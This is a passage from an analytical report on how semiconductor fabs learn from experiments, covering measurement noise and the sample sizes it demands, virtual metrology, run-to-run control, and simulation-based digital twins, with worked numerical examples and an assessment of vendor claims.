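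| Plant and time in production | Noise within a batch | Chance of missing a 1% gain | Chance of missing a 3% gain | Chance of missing a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, about 3.5 years | 0.094 | 37.5% | 18.5% | 2.5% |
| G, new process | 0.100 | 40.5% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
| A, about 1.5 years | 0.196 | 45.5% | 36.0% | 11.5% |
| C, about 1 year | 0.315 | 47.0% | 40.0% | 19.5% |
| B, unknown | 0.391 | 47.0% | 40.5% | 22.5% |

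Every plant had more than a 20% chance of missing a 3% improvement, except plant A once its product had been in production for about three and a half years. No plant was much better than chance at detecting a 1% improvement. In a companion paper (1995) on five fabs, Bohn described some experiments as little better than flipping a coin.

Noise does more harm than the miss rates alone indicate, because it also leads engineers to adopt changes that lower yield. Suppose half of all proposed changes raise yield by 3% and the other half lower it by 3%. An engineer with perfect information would adopt only the good ones and gain an average of 1.5% per trial. At plant B, the engineer would reject 40.5% of the good changes and adopt 40.5% of the bad ones, for an average gain of about 0.3%. At plant A in its best period, the average gain would be about 0.9%, so the plant would learn roughly three times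 as much from the same number of wafers. If that is equivalent to three times as many trials, plant A's cost would be about 30% lower at the same output, assuming a 20% learning rate.

Bohn's data are from before 1992, and fabs have automated and tightened their processes a great deal since then, so the noise in a modern fab is probably lower. But his figures understate the noise in the fabs he studied. He left out several anomalous batches, including a whole production period at plant A that was the noisiest in the data, and the engineer who supplied that plant's figures had chosen batches with high line yields.

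### How many wafers an answer takes

The usual remedy for noise is a bigger sample. If σ is the standard deviation between wafers and each half of the experiment has n wafers, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ·√(2/n). By the common standard, an experiment should have a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real improvement. For that, the true improvement Δ has to be about 2.8 times as large as the standard deviation of the gap. Solving for n gives

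n ≈ 16·(σ/Δ)²

wafers in each half. The next table applies this rule to three of Bohn's noise levels.

| Noise (σ) | Wafers per half to detect a 10% gain | To detect a 3% gain | To detect a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.094 (plant A, later) | 14 | 160 | 1,400 |
| 0.196 (plant A, earlier) | 61 | 680 | 6,100 |
| 0.391 (plant B) | 245 | 2,700 | 24,500 |

Splitting a single lot in half gives 12 wafers per group, too few for almost all of these cases. At plant B, an experiment to detect a 3% gain would use about 5,400 wafers, or nearly 11 weeks of output for a product that runs at 500 wafers a week. Bohn's own calculation used a more lenient standard, a 90% chance that an engineer who adopts whichever option looks better will choose correctly. Even by that standard, detecting a 1% gain took between 41 and 630 batches, depending on the plant. At plant A in its earlier period, it took 148 batches,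 more than seven weeks of production.

Because the ratio is squared, halving the noise cuts the number of wafers needed to a quarter. A fab that did so could run four times as many equally reliable trials on the same number of wafers, which on a 20% learning curve would lower cost by 36%, again as a one-time shift.

Trials need more wafers as a process matures, because the number required rises with the square of the noise relative to the gain being tested. Bohn expected engineers to find the largest improvements first, so the remaining gains keep shrinking. If the typical gain halves while the noise stays the same, each trial needs four times as many wafers, so the fab runs fewer trials per unit of output and the learning curve flattens. Muth's search model leaves out this effect because its producer sees at once whether a variant is cheaper. To keep the curve's earlier slope, a fab has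 to reduce its noise about as fast as the remaining gains shrink.

Noise fell at the plants Bohn could follow over time, but unevenly. At plant C it dropped by a third between the first year and the middle of the second, then rose, and did not fall back to that low until the third year. Noise is usually worst early in the ramp, when there is most to learn, so Bohn suggested that engineers at that stage put reducing variation ahead of raising average yield whenever the two conflict.

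### Five criteria for an experiment

Sample size is only one factor in how quickly a fab learns. Bohn and Lapré list five criteria for judging experimental methods.

**Speed** is how quickly an experiment gives its result. Bohn and Lapré measure it by the information cycle time, from planning an experiment to having analysed its result. A short cycle lets engineers fit more experiments into a year when each depends on the last. It also helps them remember why they ran the experiment and what was unusual about the conditions. Fabs can roughly halve the cycle for a few "hot" lots by sending them to the front of the queue at every machine, but this slows other wafers, and even a hot lot generally takes more than a month.

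**The signal-to-noise ratio**, Δ/σ in the formula above, is the true effect of a change divided by the standard deviation of the measured results.

**Cost per cycle** includes the wafers, but the larger costs are usually engineers' time and production capacity that could have made chips for sale. Fabs therefore ration experiments by quota. A development project might receive five normal lots and two hot lots a week, and its engineers decide how to use them. Experiments normally use all of the wafers at the start of a process's life, perhaps 5% later, and none near the end. In a model by Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), the best policy under some conditions is for a new factory to run only experiments at first, then switch entirely to production.

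**The value and variety of the ideas** matter because most ideas for changing a mature process would make it worse. A larger true improvement is easier to detect and worth more once found. Variety helps because the fab can discard failures and keep successes, so a wide spread of outcomes is better than a narrow one with the same average.

**Fidelity** is how closely test conditions match real production. A full production run has the highest fidelity, followed by a pilot line, a laboratory, a detailed simulation and a simple equation. Experiments lower on that list are generally faster, cheaper and less noisy, but their results are less relevant to the factory.

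These criteria usually conflict, although websites avoid most of the problem. Google can run an experiment on about 1% of the relevant searches, collect as many as a million observations in a day and detect an improvement of one part in 10,000. The test takes a few days, costs very little and uses real customers. A fab that changed its recipe slightly on ordinary production wafers would be using the same method. Engineers proposed it for factories decades ago under the name evolutionary operation, but Bohn and Lapré know of little use of it there.

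Fabs can also learn from production without changing anything, by looking for patterns in the variation that occurs anyway. Bohn and Lapré call this a natural experiment. It costs little more than the analysis, and the samples can be enormous, so it scores very well on speed, cost and noise. But it can't test a recipe outside the range that production already covers. It also can't separate causes that vary together. If wafers from one machine have poor yields, the machine may be at fault, or it may be receiving wafers that another machine has already damaged. Engineers who find a likely cause still test the repair with a controlled experiment before they put the machine back into production.

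### Measuring before the wafer is finished

The long wait for results comes mostly from processing layers unrelated to the experiment. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a chip with 30 layers, each taking two days. Engineers suspect something in layer 10 is making the chips run slowly and have a proposed fix.

Engineers can avoid waiting 18 days for the first nine layers by splitting a production lot that has already finished layer 9 instead of starting a new one. But if they let the lot run to the end before testing it, they wait 42 days for layers 10 to 30, plus a few more for setup and testing. If they can measure the effect right after layer 10, they wait two days for processing and save about 40. Engineers call this a short-loop experiment.

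Measuring early also removes most of the noise. A finished wafer carries the variation from all 30 layers, while a measurement of layer 10 carries mainly the variation from that layer. If every layer contributed equally and independently, the variance would fall by a factor of 30, and so would the number of wafers needed for a given level of confidence. Real layers don't contribute equally, but the example shows why measuring early can matter more than adding wafers.

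Short loops require knowledge that a fab may not have. The engineers need to know which property of layer 10 causes the slow chips, how to measure it accurately, and that the new recipe is unlikely to interfere with any later step. Most chip designs include small test structures that let engineers measure the electrical properties of a single layer. Bohn and Lapré advise engineers to watch the first full production lots closely after changing the recipe. If the finished chips don't perform as the engineers predicted from the test structures, the engineers misunderstood how those measurements relate to chip performance.

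Such substitutes can mislead, as one did in medicine. The diabetes drug Avandia lowered patients' blood sugar, the measure doctors use to judge whether a treatment is working. But after the drug went on sale, one analysis estimated that it raised the odds of death from cardiovascular causes by 64%.

Modern wafers take longer than the 60 days in the example. In 2021 the US Semiconductor Industry Association said processing a wafer took about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. At that pace, a team that needs finished chips to plan its next experiment can run about three a year. Fabs make up for part of this delay by running many experiments at once, and Bohn and Lapré mention 50 in progress as a plausible number. This works well for separate questions but helps much less when engineers are tracing a single fault, because they need each result to decide what to test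 next.

### When laboratory results slowed the factory

Experiments that are fast but unrealistic can slow learning, as happened at Bekaert, a large maker of steel wire. Its factories had hundreds of machines with hundreds of settings, and the four main stages of production strongly affected one another. In the company's central research laboratories, engineers could run small-scale experiments under controlled conditions. Lapré and two colleagues found that, on average, applying the laboratories' results slowed the rate of learning on the factory floor. The laboratories had left out features of full-scale production, such as how the equipment was arranged, and ignoring them made performance worse.

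Bekaert therefore ran most of its experiments on a special production line inside its home factory. In a second study, Lapré and Van Wassenhove (2001) compared four of the company's lines. On the line used as a learning laboratory, the cumulative number of completed improvement projects explained the rise in productivity. This is Bohn and Lapré's clearest example of a learning curve driven by experiments alone. The company set up the other three lines to repeat the success, but they struggled to learn from experiments and relied on ordinary experience instead.

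Bekaert makes steel wire rather than chips, and four production lines in one company are a small sample. But a fab also has many settings, strong links between stages and incomplete knowledge of both, the features that caused the trouble at Bekaert. A faster source of experimental results can therefore lower a fab's learning rate if engineers trust the results too much.

### Which of the five computation can change

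Of these criteria, computation can most directly improve the value of ideas. Software that screens out bad changes before they are tested saves wafers and weeks without speeding up any machine, and it can suggest changes that the engineers would not have considered.

Software can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by accounting for differences between wafers that sensors have already recorded, giving more weight to less noisy batches, and testing several changes in one experiment. Some of this improvement doesn't require AI. When Bohn visited plants, he found that engineers used even standard statistical methods rarely and erratically, though he found more awareness of them on later visits. Variation that nobody measures remains, and reducing it requires better control of the machines.

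AI lowers the cost of an experiment only where that cost is engineers' time. A trial on real wafers still occupies expensive machines, and only simulating the trial avoids that. But a simulation is less accurate, and engineers can find out how much less only by comparing it with physical wafers.

Speed depends mostly on physical processing. Films take time to deposit, and each layer can't be started until the one below is finished. Hot lots, which skip the queues, finish in about half the time of normal lots, so roughly half of a normal lot's cycle is waiting. Better scheduling could reduce that waiting, but the other half would remain.

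Software that plans and analyses experiments faster shortens only the rest of the cycle. Suppose planning, setup and analysis take five days, and software eliminates all five. In the 30-layer example, an experiment that runs to the end of the line would take 42 days instead of 47, about a tenth less. An experiment that engineers can measure right after layer 10 would take two days instead of seven, so a team could run three and a half times as many consecutive experiments in the same time.

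## Measuring and correcting every wafer with machine learning

After most processing steps, engineers measure only a few of a fab's wafers and assume that the rest are similar, because measuring the thickness of a film or the width of a line takes time on expensive tools. But the processing machines record sensor readings for every wafer. Virtual metrology ("metrology" means measurement) uses those readings to predict what a measurement would have shown. Run-to-run control then adjusts the machine's settings between wafers or batches to cancel drift. Virtual metrology gives engineers more data per wafer, and run-to-run control removes some of the variation that makes experiments hard to interpret.

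### Predicting a measurement from sensor readings

As a film deposition machine processes a wafer, its sensors record the chamber's temperature and pressure, the flow of each gas and the power of the lamps. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) uses production data from Intel in which the sensors took ten readings a second. The study kept about 30 of more than 1,000 recorded variables, the ones that process experts thought relevant to film thickness.

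These readings are hard to use directly because sensors record at different rates and leave gaps. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce each sensor's trace to summary numbers, such as its average, peak and how long it takes to settle. They also record which machine and chamber processed the wafer, since wafers from the same chamber tend to share the same prediction error.

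Engineers then match these numbers with the thicknesses of the wafers that the fab measured, and fit a model that predicts thickness from the numbers. The model can be a simple linear regression or a large neural network. Once fitted, it predicts the thickness of every wafer, including those the fab never measures.

A prediction is more useful with an estimate of how wrong it might be. Conformal prediction bases this estimate on the model's errors on wafers it was not fitted to. If 90% of those errors were below 2 nanometres (nm), a prediction of 101 nm becomes a range of 99 to 103 nm. The range should contain the true value about 90% of the time, provided new wafers resemble the old ones. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, which is larger for recipes less like those already in the data.

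### Correcting the next wafer

Machines drift as parts wear and residue builds up, so a recipe that gave a 100 nm film last month may give 104 nm today. Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, set out the most widely used method of correction. It assumes that the result Y depends on the setting u in a straight line:

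Y = b·u + a

Here b is the effect of one unit of the setting, and a is an offset that changes as the machine drifts. After each wafer, the controller updates its estimate of the offset, written â:

new â = ω·(Y − b·u) + (1 − ω)·old â

It then chooses the setting that should bring the next wafer to the target T:

u = (T − â)/b

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest wafer counts. Each earlier wafer counts (1 − ω) times as much as the one after it, so the estimate is an exponentially weighted average of the offsets so far.

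Suppose the target is 100 nm, each second of deposition adds 2 nm, and ω is 0.3. The machine has been running 50 seconds per wafer when its offset jumps from 0 to 4 nm.

| Wafer | Deposition time (seconds) | Thickness (nm) | Estimated offset afterwards (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 104.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 102.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 49.0 | 102.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 48.7 | 101.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 48.5 | 101.0 | 3.3 |

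The error shrinks by 30% with each wafer and is below 0.2 nm by the tenth. With ω = 1 the controller would correct the whole jump at once, but would also react to random differences between wafers. If a machine has no drift and its wafers vary only at random, correcting with ω = 1 raises the standard deviation of thickness by 41%, while ω = 0.3 raises it by 8%.

How often the fab measures matters as much as the formula. Suppose the offset grows by 0.1 nm per wafer. If the fab measures only the last wafer in each lot of 25 and fully corrects the offset each time, the error climbs from 0.1 to 2.5 nm during the next lot and averages 1.3 nm. If the controller gets a reading for every wafer, the error settles at 0.1/ω, or 0.33 nm with ω = 0.3. This reduction in error is the main argument for combining virtual metrology with run-to-run control.

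Ai and colleagues describe earlier work showing that a controller becomes easier to destabilise as measurements arrive later and as its value of b gets further from the truth. Suppose ω is 0.6 and each second of deposition really adds three times as much film as the controller assumes. With immediate measurements, the thickness swings above and below the target before settling there. If each measurement arrives one wafer late, the swings grow without limit. The delay disappears if a prediction of the thickness is ready before the next wafer starts.

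### How a prediction error reaches the wafer

When the controller uses a predicted thickness instead of a measured one, any error in the prediction enters the estimate of the offset. A single error has a small effect that fades. If the model overestimates one wafer's thickness by 2 nm and ω is 0.3, the next wafer comes out 0.6 nm too thin, the one after that 0.42 nm too thin, and so on. Random errors therefore largely average out.

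The weight ω affects how quickly a constant prediction error shifts the real thickness, but not the size of the final shift. If the model always predicts 2 nm too much, the controller shortens the deposition until the *predicted* thickness is 100 nm, and the real thickness settles at 98 nm. In the example of steady drift, a constant error of about 1 nm could cancel the whole benefit of correcting every wafer. Sensors lose calibration and machines change after maintenance, so a model that was accurate when engineers fitted it can easily develop such a bias. The fab must therefore still measure some wafers physically.

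One remedy is to give uncertain predictions less weight. *Gaussian Process Regression for Virtual Metrology-enabled Run-to-Run Control in Semiconductor Manufacturing* uses the model's uncertainty to adjust the controller's weight. In a case study of polishing, this gave better control than treating every prediction as equally reliable. *Run-to-run control utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index* (2013) scores the reliability of each prediction and tests the controller on simulated maintenance events that change the process. A patent, *Advanced process control system and method utilizing virtual metrology with reliance index*, rejects two earlier reliability scores because both require the actual measurement, which would make the prediction unnecessary.

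### Drift, small datasets and film deposition

Several 2026 studies measure how accurate the predictions are on real production data. Most report R², the share of the variation in the true measurements that the predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Choi and colleagues, some of whom work at Samsung, tested models on two datasets from an etching process, with 899 and 5,798 wafers. They ordered the wafers by time, fitted the models to the first 25%, used the next 15% for tuning and a first test, and kept the last 60% for a final test. Four of the models stayed fixed after the initial fitting. The others, including the team's own model, GRAPE, updated after each wafer. The table shows some results for the last 60%.

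| Model | Updates after each wafer | R², 899-wafer dataset | R², 5,798-wafer dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | No | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| Transformer (a large neural network design) | No | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Online linear regression | Yes | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| AdaOTP | Yes | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| GRAPE | Yes | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| GRAPE without its offset correction | Partly | −0.44 | −0.59 |

The fixed models failed. On the smaller dataset, the linear regression's typical error was more than seven times as large in the final test as in the first. GRAPE's R² of 0.96 in the final test is less impressive than it looks, because the quantity it predicted had jumped to a new level, and any model that followed the jump would score well. Its typical error was somewhat larger than in the first test, where its R² was only 0.19. On the larger dataset, where the change was more gradual, even the best model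 accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

Most of GRAPE's advantage comes from its offset correction, as the last row of the table shows. The correction keeps an exponentially weighted average of recent errors for each machine and chamber and adds it to the prediction, which is nearly the same arithmetic as in a run-to-run controller. GRAPE's underlying model is an ordinary linear regression. The test also favored the models that update, because they received the true measurement of each wafer right after predicting it. Virtual metrology is mainly useful to fabs that measure only a few wafers, where these models would get far fewer corrections.

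Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, found the same problem in a factory that makes a chemical for chipmaking. Their data covered about 1,200 batches over five years, during which a supplier moved production of a raw material to another site. Without refitting, many of the model's predictions were off by more than the full width of the factory's target range for its product. Refitting after every 100 batches helped little. In one comparison, refitting after every five batches cut the number of these large errors by about 80%. In the paper's wider benchmark, after the supplier's move, frequent refitting removed only about half of the medium-sized errors and 25–30% of the largest.

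The plain predictions identified only 1.9% of the batches that went outside the control limits. Flagging every batch whose 90% uncertainty range crossed a limit caught more than 80% of them. But the ranges were less reliable for batches near the upper limit, where the model made its largest errors and the factory most needs accurate predictions.

With new processes, the problem is that there are few runs to learn from. In *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain*, Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues (2026) studied a light sensor made at a research institute in Italy, where engineers wait months to measure a finished device. The researchers tried to predict the sensor's gain (how strongly it amplifies a signal) from the recipe and a few measurements of the film and the implanted layer. Their main dataset had 8.6 million measurements of individual devices on 260 wafers,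 but the wafers came from only 13 production runs. All the wafers in a run had the same recipe, so the researchers had only 13 observations for learning how the recipe affects gain.

About half the variation in gain was between runs, although with so few runs the plausible range was 3% to 74%. A Gaussian process had an R² of 0.50 on wafers from runs it had already seen, but when whole runs were held out, its predictions were on average worse than guessing each run's own average. A simpler model based on the recipe alone had an R² of 0.06 on runs it had not seen. A wafer's place in the processing order also mattered, but gain rose strongly along the order in one run and fell in three others, so a single slope fitted to all the runs described none of them.

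Han and colleagues had a more typical amount of data, 804 production wafers. Their model, which learns which process variables matter for which film layer, reached an R² of 0.723 on 126 test wafers, compared with 0.711 for a small, standard neural network. That difference is too small to mean much on so few wafers. They kept wafers from the same lot together when splitting the data, which avoids the inflated result that the Italian team got by testing on familiar runs. But they did not split the wafers by date, so the test does not show how the model would perform under drift.

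### What chipmakers say they use

Micron, a large American maker of memory chips, uses a virtual metrology system called Composite Metrology in its fabs. According to the summary of Micron's SEMICON Taiwan talk, *AI-Powered Smart Quality Ecosystem*, the system combines several models to predict measurements for every wafer from sensor data, machine condition and process context. Micron says this catches anomalies earlier and greatly reduces the time needed to approve a machine for production after maintenance.

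Micron also uses AI to classify defects. Inspection machines photograph the wafers, and engineers once sorted the pictures by type of defect, because a scratch and a ring of tiny holes point to different faults. Micron describes a system that compares new images with two million stored ones, raises some alerts within seconds, and sorts more accurately than engineers. In another account, Micron says it analyses images throughout wafer processing, assembly and testing. JTC's *Data science a driving force for success for semiconductor producer Micron*, an article from a Singapore government agency, reports that Micron's investment in data analysis shortened the ramp of new products. *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a Micron manager told a conference in September 2026 that AI was making a "huge difference" to what the company's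 defect inspection finds. He also said that only about 20% of the data behind such models is public and the rest comes from inside companies.

Intel's *Defect Classification Using Machine Vision* similarly claims that the company can now measure and classify defects on most of the wafers it produces.

In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, was using its processors and software for process control, inspection, lithography and simulation. According to IT-Online, a technology news site, TSMC uses NVIDIA's machine-learning software to reduce hundreds of thousands of process parameters, across thousands of steps, to inputs for its models. The companies say this has brought a "significant reduction in process variation" but give no figure. The site also reports that TSMC's inspection uses image models that need less relabelling and refitting when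 processes, inspection tools or types of defect change.

All of these claims come from companies describing their own systems or from a supplier describing its customer's. They are good evidence that large chipmakers use these methods routinely, but weak evidence of how much the methods help, since outsiders can't see the yield data. Routine use also means that some of the gain has already occurred. Ai and colleagues described run-to-run control as widely accepted in 2015, so recent cost curves for chips already include much of its effect.

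### What engineers can learn from the extra data

Virtual metrology predicts each wafer's measurements right after a process step, without sending the wafer to a measuring tool. In an experiment that tests a change at layer 10, this early result could save weeks of waiting. But the predictions are least reliable for the half of the lot that gets the new recipe, because the model may not have been trained on that recipe. Engineers still have to measure those wafers physically. Predictions are safer for the other half, and for checking that nothing else went wrong.

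Run-to-run control also does little for split-lot experiments, because it mainly removes slow drift from lot to lot, most of which these experiments already cancel. To make them more sensitive, the fab has to reduce variation *within* lots. That requires correcting each wafer separately, and the cause of the variation has to last long enough to be corrected. Run-to-run control helps more when engineers compare whole lots, as they do when they search ordinary production data for patterns.

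Good control can make those production data harder to interpret. In the numerical example, each second of deposition adds 2 nm of thickness, but the controller cancels the drift by shortening the deposition time from 50 seconds to about 48, so thickness stays close to 100 nm. An analyst who had only these records, without a measurement of the drift, might conclude that deposition time hardly affects thickness. The controller works only because engineers already knew the effect of deposition time, typically from a deliberate experiment.

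More elaborate models have the same problem. Han and colleagues criticise most virtual metrology for relying on correlations, and say the weights in their own model show which variables drive which layers. But the weights come from ordinary production data, in which nobody changed one variable while holding the others fixed, so they show only which variables help predict thickness. They could still be useful for deciding what to test, and Han and colleagues suggest checking them against physics and chemistry with the help of process experts.

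Passive data also cannot show what an untried recipe would do. Amirabgir and colleagues ran their model in reverse to search for recipes that should produce a given gain, and the Gaussian process labelled how far to trust each prediction, based on how close the recipe was to those already tried. They present this as a way to screen out poor recipes before fabrication. A recipe with a low-trust label could be much better or much worse than the model predicts, and the only way to find out is to make or simulate it.

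Defect classification shortens the time between a fault's first appearance and its discovery, so fewer wafers go through a faulty machine. But if a factory learns by finding and fixing many rare faults, it still has to make the same number of wafers before each one appears.

### Why the gain looks like a one-time shift

R² gives a rough upper limit on the gain in learning. If engineers can subtract everything that the sensors predict, the remaining variance is 1 − R² of the original, and the number of wafers an experiment needs falls in proportion. With the R² of 0.72 that Han and colleagues reached, the fab could run about 3.6 times as many equally reliable trials on the same number of wafers, which lowers cost by about a third on a 20% learning curve. With the 0.21 that GRAPE reached on the larger etching dataset, cost falls by 7%. Both cost reductions are generous estimates because the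 calculation assumes that the yield of a finished wafer depends on one predicted quantity, when it depends on hundreds of steps.

Sustaining a 25% learning rate instead of 20% over ten doublings of output takes about seven times as many useful trials per wafer, and sustaining 30% takes 63 times as many. If the whole increase came from reducing noise, the predictions would have to account for about 86% of the variation to sustain 25% and more than 98% to sustain 30%.

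The evidence suggests that the predictions don't improve steadily with output, which might have brought them closer to those levels. Gao and colleagues found that their model improved quickly up to about 100 batches, which took the factory about seven months at three or four batches a week, and hardly at all after that. Drift explains part of this, since old data describe a machine or a supplier that has changed, and the model needs new data just to stay as accurate. Their product was a chemical made in batches, and predictions in a fab with far more sensors might improve for longer. But variation that the sensors don't record limits all the methods in this group.

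A fab can postpone the ceiling by adding better sensors or by extending the methods to more of its hundreds of steps. The learning rate will look higher than it is until the methods cover most of the steps where they are useful. The fab also has to refit many of its models for each new process, and it has the fewest measured wafers during the early ramp.

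## Simulation in place of test wafers

Virtual metrology and run-to-run control work on wafers that a fab has already started. Simulation could save more, because it lets engineers reject a bad recipe before any wafer enters a machine. Hargrove, Wen and colleagues call the usual way of developing a chip "build, test, and wait", and say the wait for one test batch is two to three months. They work for Coventor, a simulation company owned by Lam Research, a large American maker of etching and deposition machines.

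Companies that sell or use simulation often treat four different tools as one. The term "digital twin", meaning a computer model of a process or factory that is updated with data from the real one, can refer to a model of a transistor or of a building.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Physical trial it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulation | Machine settings, materials, shape of the wafer surface | The surface after one or more process steps | Running a test wafer through those steps |
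| Surrogate model | Results of many physics simulations | An estimate of what the simulation would have given | None directly, but it allows many more simulated trials |
| Computational lithography | Circuit layout, a model of the optics and the light-sensitive film | Mask shapes that print the circuit correctly | Making a mask, printing a wafer with it and correcting the mask |
| Factory-layout twin | Building drawings, machine sizes, transport routes | A floor plan, with its bottlenecks | Installing machines and moving them later |

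### From atoms to whole structures

A physics simulation predicts what a process step does to a wafer. For an etch, engineers enter the shape of the surface, the materials in it, and the gas, pressure and power in the chamber. The software calculates how fast each point on the surface wears away and returns the new shape. Engineers can try a different pressure by changing one number and running the simulation again.

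Simulation programs work at different scales. At the smallest, density functional theory calculates how electrons are arranged around atoms, which helps engineers predict how a gas will react with a film or how well a new insulator will block current. At the scale of the machine, simulations track the gas and plasma (electrically charged gas) in the chamber. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that Lam builds virtual chambers to predict recipes and to design chambers that treat the whole wafer evenly. Virtual fabrication works between these scales, building a 3D model of a small piece of a chip one manufacturing step at a time. According to Lam Research (2026), its SEMulator3D program covers etching, deposition and lithography through the full sequence of steps.

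IT-Online reports that TSMC runs chemistry simulations 50 times faster on average with Nvidia's software. NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* gives a similar figure for Applied Materials, a large maker of chip machines. A calculation that took five days on 64 ordinary processor cores now takes about two hours on one Nvidia graphics processor. These are vendors' claims about computing time, and neither company connects them to a change in yield or cost per chip.

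Engineers can compare about 55 candidate materials in the time one used to take, and make wafers only with the most promising. This is a larger benefit than saving five days, which matters little if the next test batch takes two to three months.

### Surrogates: the same answer, sooner

A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation. Engineers run the simulation at many settings, then fit a neural network or other statistical model to predict its output from those settings.

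Suppose one run of a chamber simulation takes ten hours and engineers want to compare 100,000 combinations of settings. Simulating them all would take a million hours. If 500 runs are enough to train a surrogate that predicts each result in a second, the whole comparison takes about 5,000 hours, nearly all of it spent on the training runs. If a question needs only 50 runs, simulating them directly takes 500 hours, so training the surrogate would waste time.

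Applied Materials uses this method with Nvidia's PhysicsNeMo software. The company trains models on results from ACE+, its program for simulating several kinds of physics at once. According to the NVIDIA article, simulations of the wafer's surface shape then run up to 35 times faster, which is again a claim about computing time.

The surrogate copies any error in the simulation it learned from. If the simulation leaves out a chemical reaction on the chamber wall, the surrogate will too, and close agreement between the two won't reveal the omission. The surrogate can also be badly wrong at settings far from its training runs, so engineers usually check the best settings it finds with the full simulation before making a wafer.

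### Computing the mask

Lithography often prints features smaller than the wavelength of the light it uses. The pattern blurs, so corners come out rounded and narrow lines come out too short. Engineers compensate by distorting the mask, for example by lengthening a line so that it prints at the right length.

The software starts with the circuit the designers want. It simulates how light would pass through a mask of that shape and how the light-sensitive film would respond. It then compares the simulated print with the intended one, moves the edges of the mask shapes to reduce the difference, and repeats until the two agree closely enough. *From IC Layout to Die Photo* (2020) describes work that treats this as an inverse problem, in which the desired print is given and the software has to find the mask that produces it. The paper also mentions a neural network that estimates the best mask.

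TSMC uses Nvidia's cuLitho software for this calculation. IT-Online reports a gain of 20% to 50% in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over ordinary processors, at the same cost of ownership. Saving money would have different effects from saving time, and the figures are for the calculation, not the cost of a chip.

A faster calculation also helps only when a fab computes new masks, which it does once for each design and again for each revision, before using them on thousands of wafers. If the calculation took ten days and the software halved that, it would shorten the wait of several months for the first wafers by five days. Fabs have relied on computational lithography for decades, so the historical learning rate for chips already reflects the gains from replacing mask trials with computation.

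### Models of the building

A factory-layout twin shows where the machines stand, how wafers travel between them and where queues form, but it doesn't model how a chip works or fails. MetAI (2026), a Taiwanese software company, describes turning Micron's building drawings into 3D models for planning layouts and checking the flow of materials. TSMC is exploring a similar system, FabTwin, for comparing machine positions. R&D World lists Toyota, Foxconn and Caterpillar among the other companies building factory twins with Nvidia's software.

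These tools could lower cost by preventing construction mistakes and shortening queues. Shorter queues would also bring experimental results back sooner. But a layout twin cannot predict whether a longer etch would raise yield, so a company that has one may still run all its process experiments on physical wafers.

### How Lam's process twin works

Virtual fabrication comes closest to replacing test wafers. Lam Research sells it for both memory chips and processors. Its *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* (2026) claims that a calibrated virtual twin combined with machine learning can find systematic failures in DRAM "with less wafer experimentation". Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins* describes Lam's method in more detail for gate-all-around transistors, the newest design for processors. In these transistors,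 the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side.

Engineers enter the process steps in order, and the software builds the structure those steps should produce. Semiconductor Engineering's *Understanding Within-Wafer Variations* describes a baseline model of this kind, in which every film is perfectly even and every wall perfectly straight. Engineers then calibrate the model by measuring real wafers partway through production and adjusting parameters such as etch rates until the simulated shapes match. Lam Research's *Process Model Precision* claims that calibrated models of FinFETs, the previous transistor design, are accurate to better than a nanometre.

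Next, the engineers define what counts as a failure. The processor twin includes more than ten kinds of failure, such as a short circuit between the metal gate and the source or drain (the regions at either end of the channel), a contact that does not reach the layer below, and leftover material that an etch should have removed. The software searches each simulated structure for these failures.

The software then varies the process settings at random around their normal values and builds the structure many times. This Monte Carlo experiment shows how often each failure occurs. Finally, a machine-learning program searches for new targets that reduce all the failures together. In one example, it shortened the growth of a crystal layer so that neighbouring regions no longer touched. According to the article, the twin produces similar guidance for hundreds of parameters.

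| Result in the simulated process | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuits between the gate and the source or drain | about 80% | near zero |
| Short circuits between neighbouring crystal regions | about 69% | about 4% |
| Structures with no modelled failure | 1.6% | 87.2% |

With a starting pass rate of 1.6%, the process probably had several targets well off centre, which is when large gains are easiest to find. The improvement would probably be much smaller in a process that engineers had already tuned for a year.

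The method's main advantage is that it can change many settings at once. Fabs usually rank yield problems by size and fix them one at a time, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Fabtex Yield Optimizer improves processes for high-volume Manufacturing*, which describes a Lam product based on the same approach. Fixing one problem can make another worse. A process with 500 steps has 124,750 pairs of steps, and testing each pair in its own split lot of 24 wafers would take about three million wafers. Physical experiments can test several changes together, but a simulation can examine far more combinations.

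### How many wafers it saves

Lam's claims about savings are vague. The Silicon Semiconductor article says Fabtex saves fabs "multiple weeks" in reaching a target yield, but does not say how many wafers it saves. It describes two unnamed customers. One corrected a defect in a new product before production began and saved "months". The other had a defect caused by interactions between steps from the start to the middle of the process. Fabtex identified the steps responsible and recommended a correction, which the customer confirmed on real silicon. This is a useful success, but the supplier chose the example and gave no yield figures.

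*Building the Digital Twin Backbone*, from the chip industry trade association SEMI, reports a claim by Surya Kalidindi of the software company Multiscale Technologies that his methods replace half of the trials on silicon with calibrated simulations. If that were true across a whole fab, each wafer would yield twice as much useful learning. On a 20% learning curve, that would produce a one-time cost reduction of 20%.

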